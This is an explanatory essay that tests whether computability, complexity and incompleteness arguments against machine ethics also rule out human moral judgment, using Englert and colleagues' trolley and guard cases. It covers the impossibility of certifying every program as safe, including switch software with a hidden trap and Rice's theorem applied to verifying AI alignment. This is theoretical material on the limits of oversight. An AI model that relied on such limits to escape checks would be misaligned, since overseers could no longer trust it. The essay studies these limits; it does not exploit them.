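# Impossibility arguments against machine ethics, and whether they apply equally to humans

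## What the arguments say and the theorems they use

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how people can make machines that judge and act morally. Impossibility arguments against it go from theorems of logic and computer science to the conclusion that no machine can be reliably moral. Everyone in this debate accepts the theorems, but they disagree about whether a theorem about programs or formal systems supports a conclusion about moral conduct, and whether the same reasoning applied to people would show that they cannot be reliably moral either.

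The arguments fall into three families, which differ in the mathematics they borrow.

Computability arguments go back to Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that for some classes of yes-or-no questions, no algorithm answers every question correctly. If the right act depends on the answers to such questions, a machine that runs an algorithm must sometimes choose wrongly or never choose. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) makes this point with a variant of the trolley problem. A related argument is that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will behave well.

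Complexity arguments hold that a machine computing exact answers to many moral problems would not finish in time to act. When stated precisely, these problems, such as finding the combination of actions that would do the most good, belong to classes for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Incompleteness arguments use the two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. The argument is that if a machine reasons from a moral theory formalized as such a system, the theory will leave some moral questions unanswered.

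### Implicit and explicit ethical machines

The term "ethical machine" covers very different devices, and most of the field uses distinctions drawn by the philosopher James Moor. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor calls a machine an implicit ethical agent when its designers have built the ethical considerations into it. Examples are a cash machine that has to pay out the right amount and a cockpit device that warns a pilot of another plane on a collision path. Neither device represents a moral principle, and Moor describes them as having "designed reflexes".

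An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, it acts from ethics and not merely according to it. The weakest of his categories, below the implicit agent, is the ethical impact agent, which is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The strongest is the full ethical agent, which has an explicit agent's abilities and also consciousness, intentionality and free will. The normal adult human is the prime example. Moor thinks machine ethics can make progress without settling whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent, and he recommends the explicit agent as the target. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the essay, Moor (2007) adds that the difference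 between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only one of degree.

Most of the impossibility arguments apply to explicit agents, since they concern a machine that has to work out an answer from a description of the case. The argument about inspection is broader because it concerns whether somebody could have checked a program beforehand, a question that applies to any program, including a cash machine's.

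### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

Proving that no algorithm can do something requires an exact account of what an algorithm is. Turing's account uses an imaginary machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes. The machine has an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. It is always in one of finitely many states. A finite table of rules specifies, for each state and scanned symbol, which symbol to print, whether to move one square left or right or stay put, and which state to enter next. For example, a machine needs only two rules to alternate forever between leaving a square blank and printing a mark.

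Turing put no limit on the tape or the number of steps, which makes the model far more powerful than any real computer. So if no Turing machine can compute something, no computer that anyone could build can compute it either. Turing also showed how to write one machine's rule table as a string of symbols on another machine's tape. A single universal machine can read any such table and imitate the machine it describes. This means programs can be inputs to other programs, which the proof about halting depends on.

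The Church–Turing thesis, named after Alonzo Church and Turing, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that an effective, or mechanical, method can compute. A method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives the result in finitely many steps when carried out without error, needs no equipment beyond pencil and paper, and requires no insight or ingenuity from the person following it. There is good evidence for the thesis, but it is not a theorem, because "effective" is an informal notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists reasons to accept it, including that every effectively calculable function examined so far has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine, and that the many independent attempts to define the notion exactly all picked out the same class of functions.

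Turing argued for his thesis by analysing what a "computer" can do, which in 1936 meant a clerk who did sums by rote. Such a clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at once, be in only one of a limited number of states of mind, and alter only one square at a time. The thesis therefore covers people when they work by rote. Whether it also covers everything else they do with their minds is a separate question, and Englert and colleagues decline to take a position on it.

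### Decision problems and the halting problem

A decision problem is a class of yes-or-no questions, each given as a finite input. An example is the question "Is this number prime?" asked of every whole number. An algorithm decides the problem if it stops and gives the right answer on every input, and a problem is undecidable if no single algorithm does this. Only a class of questions can be undecidable, because either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" answers any single yes-or-no question correctly, even if nobody knows which.

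Most decision problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves them. An algorithm is a finite text, so one can number all the algorithms, but Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that there are too many decision problems to number in this way. Turing gave a specific and rather practical example, the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program B and any input y, whether B ever stops when it runs on y.

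The proof starts from the assumption that some program H solves the problem, meaning that H always stops and always answers correctly. H could then be used to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program B and uses H to find out whether B stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no.

Suppose D runs on its own text. If D stops, then H, being correct, must have output "yes", which makes D loop forever. If D does not stop, then H must have output "no", which makes D stop. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so D cannot exist, and therefore neither can H.

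Englert and colleagues list three ways that any program offered as a solution can fail, and at least one must occur on some input: it wrongly answers "stops", wrongly answers "does not stop", or gives no answer. The program will fail on infinitely many inputs, because a finite number of failures could be fixed with a table of corrections. A program can still answer yes correctly for every yes-instance, and never give a wrong answer, by running B on y and reporting when B stops. If B never stops, the simulation also runs forever and the program gives no answer.

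### Rice's theorem

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction. Reducing problem X to problem Y means giving a mechanical way to turn every question in X into a question in Y with the same answer. An algorithm for Y would then also solve X, so if X is undecidable, Y must be too.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice used this to prove the much more general result that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The more important restriction is that the theorem covers only a program's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs, and not features of its text. One such feature, an example from Gumbau Mezquita (2026), *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is whether a machine's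 description has at most 100 states, which an algorithm can decide by counting them.

The reduction starts with a non-trivial property of behaviour, P, and a program that never gives any output. Assume that this program lacks P. (If it has P, work with "not P" instead, which is exactly as hard to decide.) Choose a program G that has P. For any program B and input y, write a new program N that first runs B on y, discards the result, and then runs G on N's own input. If B stops on y, N behaves just like G, so it has P. If B does not stop on y, N never gives any output, so it lacks P. A method for deciding which programs have P could therefore be used to decide whether B stops on y, and no method can do that for every B and y.

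Gumbau Mezquita takes P to be safe behaviour and concludes that no verifier can decide for every program whether it behaves safely. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not rule out a proof that a particular program has the property.

### Polynomial and exponential time, P, NP and NP-hardness

A decidable problem can still be infeasible to solve in practice. Complexity theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* introduces, measures an algorithm's running time by the largest number of basic steps it takes on any input of length n. This worst-case figure does not by itself show how many steps the algorithm takes on typical inputs.

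The important difference is between polynomial growth (n, n², n³) and exponential growth (2ⁿ). Suppose a relief coordinator has 30 possible measures, any of which may help or hinder any other. Rating each measure separately takes 30 steps. Rating every combination takes 2³⁰ steps, a little over a billion, or about 34 years at one per second. A computer that rates a billion combinations per second would finish in about a second, but it would need 13 days for 50 measures and about 39 billion years for 90. A machine a thousand times faster could handle about ten more measures in the same time.

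Complexity theorists call a decision problem feasible if some algorithm decides it in polynomial time, and P is the class of all such problems. Deciding whether two numbers share a divisor greater than 1 is in P, because Euclid's method takes at most about five divisions per digit. NP is the class of problems for which a yes-answer can be checked quickly, given suitable evidence. One example is whether some round trip visits every city on a list once without exceeding a given total distance. A proposed trip can be checked by adding up its distances, but no known polynomial-time method for finding such a trip works for every list.

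Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, and the usual conjecture is that they differ. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a related result, VP ≠ VNP, which is the analogue of P ≠ NP for computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the result. An internal research version of the company's Claude model found the proof and wrote the paper, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) reported that P versus NP itself was still open at the end of that month.

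A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, which makes it at least as hard as all of them. The term covers optimization problems, such as finding the shortest round trip, as well as yes-or-no problems. If P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm that is correct on all inputs. An argument from NP-hardness therefore depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which nearly everyone in the field accepts.

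Two larger classes also come up in work on moral decisions. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and EXP contains those that an algorithm can decide in exponential time. Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP is contained in the next. P and EXP are proven to differ, so the hardest problems in EXP, such as deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board, provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. A problem is called intractable if it can be solved in principle, but only with time or memory that grows too fast.

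### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

A formal system consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or the negation. Gödel's theorems apply to a system F that meets these conditions:

- F is consistent.
- An algorithm can list F's axioms, so that a computer can check whether a purported proof really is one.
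- F contains enough arithmetic, which means a few basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers. The second theorem needs slightly more than the first.

The first theorem is that any such F is incomplete, meaning that some sentence in its language is neither provable nor refutable in F. The second is that F cannot prove its own consistency.

Gödel's proof assigns a code number to every formula and every proof. "The proof with number x proves the formula with number y" then becomes a statement about numbers, which F can prove or refute for any particular x and y. The diagonalization lemma gives a sentence G for which F proves that G holds if and only if no number codes a proof of G. Suppose F proved G. That proof would have a code number, and F could verify that the number codes a proof of G, so F would prove that G has a proof. By the equivalence, F would then also prove not-G and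 be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G. To show that F does not prove not-G either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a modified sentence that makes this assumption unnecessary.

The second theorem comes from carrying out the first half of this reasoning inside F. F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

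The theorems apply only to systems that meet every condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists several theories that the theorems do not cover because they lack the required arithmetic. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and so are the elementary theories of the real numbers and of Euclidean geometry. Incompleteness is also relative to a system. Adding G to F as a new axiom gives a larger system that proves G but has an unprovable sentence of its own, and no mechanically generated list of further axioms makes the system complete. Wolchover's *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* quotes the logician Rachael Alvir, who says Gödel noted in 1931 that his sentences were undecidable only relative to one system and that a larger one could settle them.

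In that remark, "undecidable" describes a single sentence that a given system neither proves nor refutes, whereas in "the halting problem is undecidable" it describes a class of questions that no algorithm answers. Logicians use both senses, but this report will use only the second. The two are connected, because if a consistent system with checkable proofs were complete, an algorithm could answer any question in its language by going through all possible proofs until it found a proof of the sentence or its negation.

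### Four meanings of "reliably moral"

All these theorems are exact, and "reliably moral" is not. People who use the phrase may have any of four standards in mind.

An agent is *right in every case* if it gives the right verdict or does the right thing in each situation of a given class. This standard presupposes that each of those situations has a right answer. An agent fails it by getting even one situation wrong or by never answering in one.

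A weaker requirement is that an agent *always reach a decision*, even if some decisions are wrong. A program that answers "stops" to every instance of the halting problem meets this requirement, though infinitely many of its answers are wrong. Adding a deadline makes the requirement much stronger, since without one an agent that takes a century to decide still meets it.

An agent may be *certified in advance*, meaning that somebody can establish before it acts that it will behave as required, either by running a test program on it or by giving a formal proof. This standard concerns what the inspector can show, so an agent could be right in every case even if nobody could prove it. Certifying one particular agent is also different from having a single method that correctly sorts every possible agent into safe and unsafe.

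Or it may be *wrong no more often than a stated rate*, say once in a thousand cases of a certain kind. Moor similarly wants to assess a robot's ethical competence as people assess each other's, by looking at its decisions and the justifications it offers. He expects it to do well in some situations and badly in others, and he does not demand perfection, since people are ethically competent without it. A rate means little unless one also specifies which cases it covers. This takes some care when there are infinitely many possible inputs, because the share of instances that count as hard can depend heavily on how one encodes them, as Englert and colleagues point out.

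The three families of argument assume different standards on this list. Englert and colleagues require a machine to be right in every case, with no deadline. Arguments from Rice's theorem assume that a reliable machine is one certified in advance, usually in the strong form that Gumbau Mezquita adopts, where a single verifier must handle every program. Complexity arguments require the right answer in every case and add a deadline, so the machine must find the best option before it has to act, however difficult the input.

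Most incompleteness arguments assume that a reliable agent always reaches a decision, meaning that its moral theory proves or refutes every moral sentence put to it. Others concern certification. The second incompleteness theorem can be used to object that a moral system cannot prove its own consistency, and Gumbau Mezquita uses the first to argue that a system might be safe even if the inspector's chosen framework contains no proof that it is. None of the three families of arguments uses an error rate as its standard.

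## How to test whether an argument also rules out human judgment

All three families of impossibility argument set a standard of moral reliability and use a theorem to show that no machine can meet it. If people cannot meet the standard either, and some people are nevertheless reliable enough to make moral decisions, then the standard is stricter than moral reliability requires. The parity test checks for this by putting a human in the machine's place and asking whether the argument still goes through. It has four steps:

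1. Name the standard S that the argument requires a reliable agent to meet.
2. State the theorem in the form "nothing in class C meets S".
3. Ask whether humans belong to C, or fail S for some other reason.
4. If either is true, and some humans are still reliable enough to be trusted with moral decisions, conclude that S is not necessary for moral reliability.

An argument that also rules out these humans proves too much, meaning its reasoning would establish a conclusion readers have good reason to reject.

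As a crude example, suppose the relief coordinator described earlier has one day to choose which of 50 measures to take. Somebody argues that no machine can be trusted with the choice because no machine could rate every combination in time. Here S is rating every combination before choosing, and C is the class of agents that rate at most a billion combinations per second and so would need at least 13 days to rate them all. Human coordinators belong to C. If some of them still choose well enough to deserve the job, then choosing well does not require rating every combination, and the argument fails because it assumes otherwise, even though its arithmetic is correct.

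The more serious arguments each combine a theorem with a claim that the theorem does not support, namely that a reliable agent must meet a standard S. A single reliable human who does not meet S is a counterexample to that claim.

Step 4 relies on a weaker standard. Trusting a judge or a doctor with moral decisions means believing that she will be wrong no more often than is tolerable in the cases she is likely to face. The test assumes that some people meet this standard, though anyone who doubts it will want to see their error rates measured.

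The second half of step 3 matters because many of the theorems concern algorithms or formal systems, and people may be neither. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, argues that Gödel's theorem applies to human thinking only if people never make mistakes and reason only by formal rules of inference. Experiments contradict both assumptions. For instance, when psychologists asked people to estimate magnitudes, a third of the participants were off by roughly 30,000%. So Gödel's theorem may not apply to people, but this is partly because they make mistakes, which means they are not right in every case.

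Charlesworth also gives a theorem that covers people without assuming that they are infallible. He treats an agent, which could be a person, a committee or an AI system, as a function from coded inputs to coded outputs, and counts only its first answer to each question. Asked about a particular program, the agent has to state either that the program halts or that it does not. According to the theorem, either no Turing machine can reproduce the agent's answers, or there is a specific halting question that the agent cannot answer correctly, or both. This is because a Turing machine that reproduced the answers would be a candidate solution to the halting problem. Every candidate fails on some input, and the agent would fail on the same one. Someone could still hold that no Turing machine could reproduce human answers, but human fallibility alone does not exempt people from the theorem.

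### Turing's plea for fair play

Turing used this kind of reasoning to defend machine intelligence. In his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), a talk to the London Mathematical Society about a planned computer, he considered an objection based on the theorems. For some logical systems, no machine can sort all formulas into provable and unprovable ones, so a machine built to do this must sometimes give no answer. The objection was that a mathematician would look for new methods of proof, and so ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula.

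Turing replied that this comparison was unfair. The machine's designers could arrange for it to give occasional wrong answers instead of no answer. The mathematician would also blunder when trying new techniques, but people would give him another chance, while "the machine would probably be allowed no mercy". Turing accepted that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, and that several theorems come close to proving this. But he thought the theorems did not establish how much intelligence is possible in a machine that "makes no pretence at infallibility".

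Turing returned to the subject in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he called it the "mathematical objection". For any given question-answering machine, one can construct a question that it will answer wrongly or not at all. The question asks whether a machine of a certain description will ever answer "Yes" to anything. Turing's short reply was that people had asserted "without any sort of proof" that the human intellect has no such limitations. He thought the objection needed a fuller answer, since a person who sees that the machine's answer is wrong does genuinely feel superior. But he pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that the person has beaten only one machine, while another might answer the question correctly.

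In a radio talk from about 1951, Turing said more about what should replace infallibility. He believed that a mathematician's mistakes are an unavoidable consequence of being able to find entirely new methods, and that the most reliable people rarely find any. A machine that resembled the human mind would also make mistakes, but it would make true statements more often than false ones. Producing every truth sooner or later would not be enough, because a machine that prints all possible statements does that, and its verdicts are worthless. Turing did not think he could make this standard exact, but it concerns how often an agent is right, and the impossibility arguments leave out standards of that kind.

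According to *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection* (Piccinini, 2003), Turing saw no upper bound to the number of mathematical truths that people could prove, because they can invent new rules, and he thought a machine could learn to do the same. This claim goes further than his point that people also fail. But if a fixed program determines all of the machine's learning, that program is itself an algorithm, and the theorems apply to it.

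*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* objects to Turing's reply on the grounds that the natural way to model a machine that may make mistakes is as a probabilistic Turing machine, and the incompleteness results hold for these machines too. But Turing claimed in 1947 that a machine can be intelligent without doing what the theorems forbid, so it makes no difference that the theorems also cover probabilistic machines. This would be a good objection if he had claimed that a machine could do what the theorems forbid by making random errors.

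Critics of AI in qualitative research object that models hallucinate, or make up content. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) applies Turing's reply that humans make mistakes too. This reply shows that hallucinations alone don't prove machines incapable of the analysis, but it doesn't show that a model makes few enough of them to be useful.

Turing was writing about intelligence, and his reply is harder to apply to ethics. He wanted the machine to have a second chance, like a mathematician who withdraws a bad proof, but that chance may not exist after a lethal shot. A soldier's mistake can be just as irreversible. People remain fallible when the stakes are high, though high stakes are a good reason to demand a lower error rate from whoever makes the decision.

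### Three ways to resist the test

A defender of an impossibility argument can deny that the theorem applies to humans. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose do this when they argue from Gödel's theorem that the mind is not a machine. But to save an argument about moral reliability, the defender has to show that some people meet S, for example that they judge correctly in the cases where an algorithm must fail. Estrada (2018), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, points out that "there are some things machines cannot do" does not imply that humans can do things machines cannot. Even if the mind is not a Turing machine, people still have limited information and time.

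The defender could instead consistently accept that humans are not reliably moral either. The political philosopher David Estlund notes in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011) that if people will not meet a standard, this might count against their behaviour rather than against the standard. The defender would still have to show that moral reliability requires S, even though people ordinarily trust some agents more than others without expecting any of them to meet S.

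This option also removes the contrast between humans and machines. If neither a doctor nor a program is reliable in the relevant sense, the argument gives no reason to prefer the doctor, and somebody still has to decide how to treat the patient. The argument has more force when nobody needs to act. If no agent is reliable enough to decide whom to kill, one could conclude that neither humans nor machines should make that decision.

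Finally, the defender can argue that S applies only to machines. There may be good reasons to ask more of machines than of people, such as the number of decisions one faulty program can affect. Estrada gives the example of holding driverless vehicles to stricter safety standards than human drivers, which he does not think is necessarily unethical.

But the defender has to justify S itself, not just some standard stricter than the human one. Suppose people make one wrong decision in 1,000 cases, and there is a good reason to allow machines only one in 100,000. The impossibility theorems do not show that machines cannot meet this standard. A requirement that machines never be wrong may be unattainable, but in that case imposing it amounts to a ban on machines, and the defender needs a moral argument for the ban, which the theorems cannot provide.

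### "Ought implies can"

Another reason to doubt an impossible standard is the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually associate with Immanuel Kant. If nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do, and no agent can always be right, then no agent has a duty to always be right.

How much this establishes depends on how one reads the principle that "ought" implies "can", as Stern (2004) explains in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*. James Griffin reads it strongly, as meaning that there are no moral norms beyond human capacities. He uses this against utilitarianism, arguing that people usually can neither calculate nor act on what would maximize general utility. Stern thinks the most plausible argument for the principle is that it is wrong to blame people for what they cannot control. That argument supports only the weaker claim that blame implies "can", since an act may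 be wrong even if the agent is not to blame for it.

On the weaker reading, a decision can be wrong even if no algorithm could have got it right. The mistake still counts toward the error rate and harms its victims just as much. But the agent's inability to avoid every such mistake would be a poor reason to say it had neglected a duty.

It also matters whether people fail a standard because they cannot meet it or because they will not. Estlund proposes that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. By this definition, people who cannot bring themselves to be impartial may still be able to be, so impartiality could be their duty. A critic might therefore say that humans can meet S but don't, whereas machines can't. This reply fails if S requires being right in every case, because people also make mistakes when they lack information or time, and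 trying harder will not always prevent those.

However, "ought implies can" is no objection to a rule that people can obey by not acting. A surgeon who cannot perform an operation safely has no duty to perform it safely, but she may well have a duty not to operate. Similarly, everyone can obey the rule "use a machine only if it is right in every case" by never using a machine, so the principle does not count against that rule. The parity test does, because the corresponding rule for people would stop every doctor and judge from making moral decisions.

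An unreachable standard may also be useful as an ideal to approach. Stern suggests that a moral rule beyond human capacities can still inspire people. He quotes the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that the idea of perfection can move people in a way that a mediocre standard cannot. This seems to me a good defence of ideals, but it does not defend the impossibility arguments.

An agent can come closer to perfection without reaching it, so the ideal is a reason to improve machines and compare them with humans, not to reject every machine.

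Getting closer to an ideal in one respect is not always an improvement, though. Estlund discusses this as the problem of second-best: when several things are good as a package, having only some of them may not be good at all. His example is that steak sauce is good with steak, but not necessarily without it. Similarly, an ideal medical program would answer every case correctly. A program that stops referring its hardest cases to a doctor and answers them itself gets closer to answering every case, but it becomes worse if most of its new answers are wrong.

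### Two frequent slips

Even if no method works for all machines, someone may still be able to know that a particular machine works. People sometimes wrongly infer that nobody can. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts, but a program that counts down from ten and stops at zero clearly halts. Proofs are possible for much larger programs too. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes a tool that proves that programs terminate and can handle fragments of more than 20,000 lines. They tested it on device drivers, the programs that let a computer control its hardware. In *Proving Program Termination* (2011), the same researchers stress that, contrary to popular belief, such proofs are "not always impossible". No tool of this kind will succeed on every program, but that does not cast doubt on the proofs it finds. Likewise, a hospital may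 have no interview that identifies every good surgeon and still have excellent evidence that a particular surgeon is good.

The other slip is to infer "fails often" from "fails in some case". Any program offered as a solution to the halting problem fails on infinitely many inputs, but this does not tell us how frequent the failures are. A program that gave wrong answers only for square numbers would fail on infinitely many inputs, but on just 1,000 of the first million positive whole numbers (0.1%) and 0.0001% of the first trillion.

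The theorem gives no failure rate, so it does not show that failures are this rare either. A low rate on ordinary cases may not be reassuring if an opponent can choose the inputs, because someone who knows a machine's critical question can ask it every time.

### Why parity is not evidence of reliability

An argument against machines that would also rule out trustworthy humans fails as an objection to machines, but its failure is not evidence that any machine is reliable. Even the best judge sometimes reaches the wrong verdict, but that is no reason to decide trials by tossing coins. Estrada similarly says of Turing's plea that calling a standard unfair does not imply that the machine can think. Justifying trust in a particular machine's moral decisions requires evidence about how it handles such decisions, including how often it is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

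## Moral choices that no algorithm can always get right

Englert and colleagues describe situations in which one of two choices is clearly right and the agent has all the information that determines which, yet no algorithm makes the right choice every time. They work up to these situations through four versions of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to intervene when a runaway trolley is about to hit people.

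In the first version, a trolley is heading for a group of children, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will severely injure some workmen. Neither choice is simply right. In the second, the trolley is heading harmlessly for an abandoned track, but a known villainess stands at the switch, ready to send it toward the workmen. The bystander can stop her only by shooting her, but she is changing her mind at that moment, so the shot would injure her needlessly. In the third, she does pull the lever, but the switch has rusted and won't move. The shot is again needless, but the bystander doesn't know this.

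Englert and colleagues say that a human can't do the right thing in these three cases any more than a robot can, because either there is no right choice or the agent can't recognize it. So they already accept that people aren't always right. To find a limit that might apply only to machines, they need a case where the available information determines which choice is right.

### The guard and the engineer

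In the fourth version, an automatic switch is about to replace the rusted one. Its engineer is the villainess, who appears to have reformed. Her software might still contain a trap, such as an instruction to send a trolley toward the workmen on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals. She delivers the switch in person and hands over the source code, and a guard detains her while checking the code. The guard must eventually release her and let her install the switch if no input could ever make the software do harm, and must keep her in custody otherwise.

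The guard is a person in case 4a and a robot in case 4b. Case 4c is the same as 4b, except that the engineer also promises that her software runs in linear time. This means, for some fixed number c, it finishes within c·n + c steps on any input of n bits.

The robot guard has no deadline in any of these cases. Englert and colleagues deliberately set none, because a limit on how long the robot may detain an innocent person would only make its task harder. Even with unlimited time, no algorithm can choose correctly for every piece of software the engineer might bring.

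### Why fast software can still hide a trap

The halting problem is hard because a program may run forever, but the promise in case 4c is that the engineer's software never does. The robot can therefore test any particular input by running the software on it and waiting for the result. It cannot test every input this way, because there are infinitely many.

Proposition 10 of the paper states that no algorithm can always tell whether some input makes a linear-time program execute a particular instruction, here the one that diverts the trolley. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem:

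1. Take any program B and any input y for it.
2. Write switch software A that contains B and y. When A receives a signal of n bits, it ignores what the signal says and runs B on y for n steps.
3. If B stops within those n steps, A diverts the trolley. Otherwise A finishes without doing anything.

A runs as the engineer promised because it never simulates more than n steps, and the bookkeeping adds only a constant factor. If B stops after N steps, any signal of at least N bits diverts the trolley. If B never stops, no signal diverts it. A robot that could always tell whether A is harmful could therefore solve the halting problem.

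The robot can avoid ever releasing a dangerous engineer. It can test every one-bit signal, then every two-bit signal, and so on, and release nobody until it is certain the software is harmless. If the software is harmful, the robot will eventually find a signal that proves it. But if the software is harmless, the testing never ends, so the robot detains every honest engineer forever. A more sophisticated robot could release many of them by proving their software harmless, but no robot can release all of them without sometimes releasing a dangerous one.

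The proof also relies on signals of unlimited length. If a real switch accepts at most a million bits, the robot can check A by sending it one million-bit signal, because A's behaviour depends only on the signal's length and a longer signal just gives B more time. If B would stop only after two million steps, no signal the switch accepts is long enough to trigger the trap, so it can never hurt anybody. Other software may respond to a signal's content, and then the robot might have to try 2ⁿ signals of each length n. That could take far too long, but the problem would still be decidable.

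### Putting a person in the guard's place

Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the human guard in case 4a. Slashdot's summary of their paper, *Halting Problem Proves That Lethal Robots Cannot Correctly Decide To Kill Humans*, addressed the question they were avoiding by pointing out that if the human brain is a Turing machine, people can't solve this problem either.

The same limit applies to real people, whether or not the brain is a Turing machine. The engineer's software can be any length, so some programs would take more than a lifetime to read. Two programs can be identical in everything the guard has time to read, but the rest can make one harmful and the other harmless. The guard has to treat both engineers the same way, and so is wrong about one of them.

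That comparison is a little unfair, since the robot has unlimited time and memory. Suppose instead that the human guard never dies, never gets tired and never runs out of paper. If she always chose correctly, she would do something no algorithm can. Nobody has shown that a person could do this, even with those advantages, and people have had trouble analyzing some very small programs.

Much of that experience comes from the Busy Beaver problem, which asks how long a Turing machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before stopping. Answering it requires determining whether each machine of that size ever stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) established the value for five states, the first new one in over 40 years. Hundreds of people joined the discussions, and their software had to handle 181,385,789 machines. Thirteen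 of these needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ apparently chaotic steps before settling into an endless loop.

People are stuck on six-state machines, and so far AI systems are too. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, counted 1,094 unresolved six-state machines in August 2026. One of them, Antihydra, in effect keeps track of two numbers, a and m, which start at 0 and 4. If m is even, the machine adds 2 to a and replaces m with 3m/2 + 2. If m is odd, it subtracts 1 from a and replaces m with (3m + 3)/2. The pairs begin (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36). Antihydra stops if m is ever odd when a is 0. If odd and even values of m come up about equally often, a tends to grow and the machine will probably never stop, but nobody has proved this.

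An engineer could use Antihydra as program B in the reduction. Her software would be short and its workings completely clear, but today neither a human guard nor a robot could say whether it is harmless. Dos Santos and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI system that found similar arithmetic descriptions for eleven more six-state machines. The descriptions make these machines easier to study, but no one yet knows whether they stop.

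Some questions like this eventually get answers. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, published a proof of the hypothesis on November 20, 2026, 167 years after it was first proposed. The computer-checked version is 17 million lines long, and no version exists that a person could reasonably read. A guard can now release an engineer whose software depends on that machine, but only by trusting a computer's check of the proof.

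To do better than every robot, the human guard would sometimes need insight that goes beyond any fixed set of axioms. If she used only proofs from a fixed set, a robot could go through all possible proofs in order and find the same ones. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a 748-state machine that stops only if ZF, a standard system of axioms for set theory, contradicts itself. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but ZF can't prove this. A guard who trusts ZF would release the engineer anyway, probably correctly, but so would a robot with the consistency of ZF as an extra axiom. To keep an advantage, the human guard would need an endless supply of correct new assumptions that no program could generate.

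Even an ability beyond any algorithm would have limits. A guard with an oracle, a device that always answers halting questions about ordinary programs correctly, would get every version of case 4 right. But if the engineer also had an oracle and built it into the switch, the guard would face the same difficulty, because a machine with a halting oracle can't decide whether machines like itself halt. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) explains that this is Turing's argument repeated one level up.

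So real people can't be right in every version of case 4, and idealized people could be right only if they had an ability nobody has demonstrated. We still trust some people to decide whom to detain. Moral reliability therefore doesn't require being right in every such case, and failing to meet that standard doesn't make the robot less fit for the job than a person.

### What the theorem refutes, and what it does not excuse

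Englert and colleagues were mainly arguing against promises about autonomous weapons. Some advocates had suggested that programming the laws of war into a weapon would make it morally superior to a soldier. Proposition 10 refutes the claim that such a weapon would always act rightly. In the paper's military example, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving cars, and army drones land on suspicious vehicles to inspect their software. A drone is supposed to use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. No drone could always get this right, but it doesn't follow that soldiers inspecting the same software would make fewer mistakes.

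Englert and colleagues also worry that governments could misuse their result by calling a robot's war crime "an unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception". The theorem rules out an algorithm that is right about all software, but it doesn't show that any particular mistake was unavoidable. A court could still ask whether a better program, a longer inspection or a decision not to shoot would have prevented the deaths.

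### Passamonti's drone

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses the halting problem to argue that a machine may never reach a moral decision at all. He is concerned with explicit ethical machines that infer their moral principles from examples. His own example is a military drone that finds its target surrounded by human shields. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The drone's dilemma can be written as a "constrained algorithmic moral question", a moral problem in a form that a Turing machine could work on.
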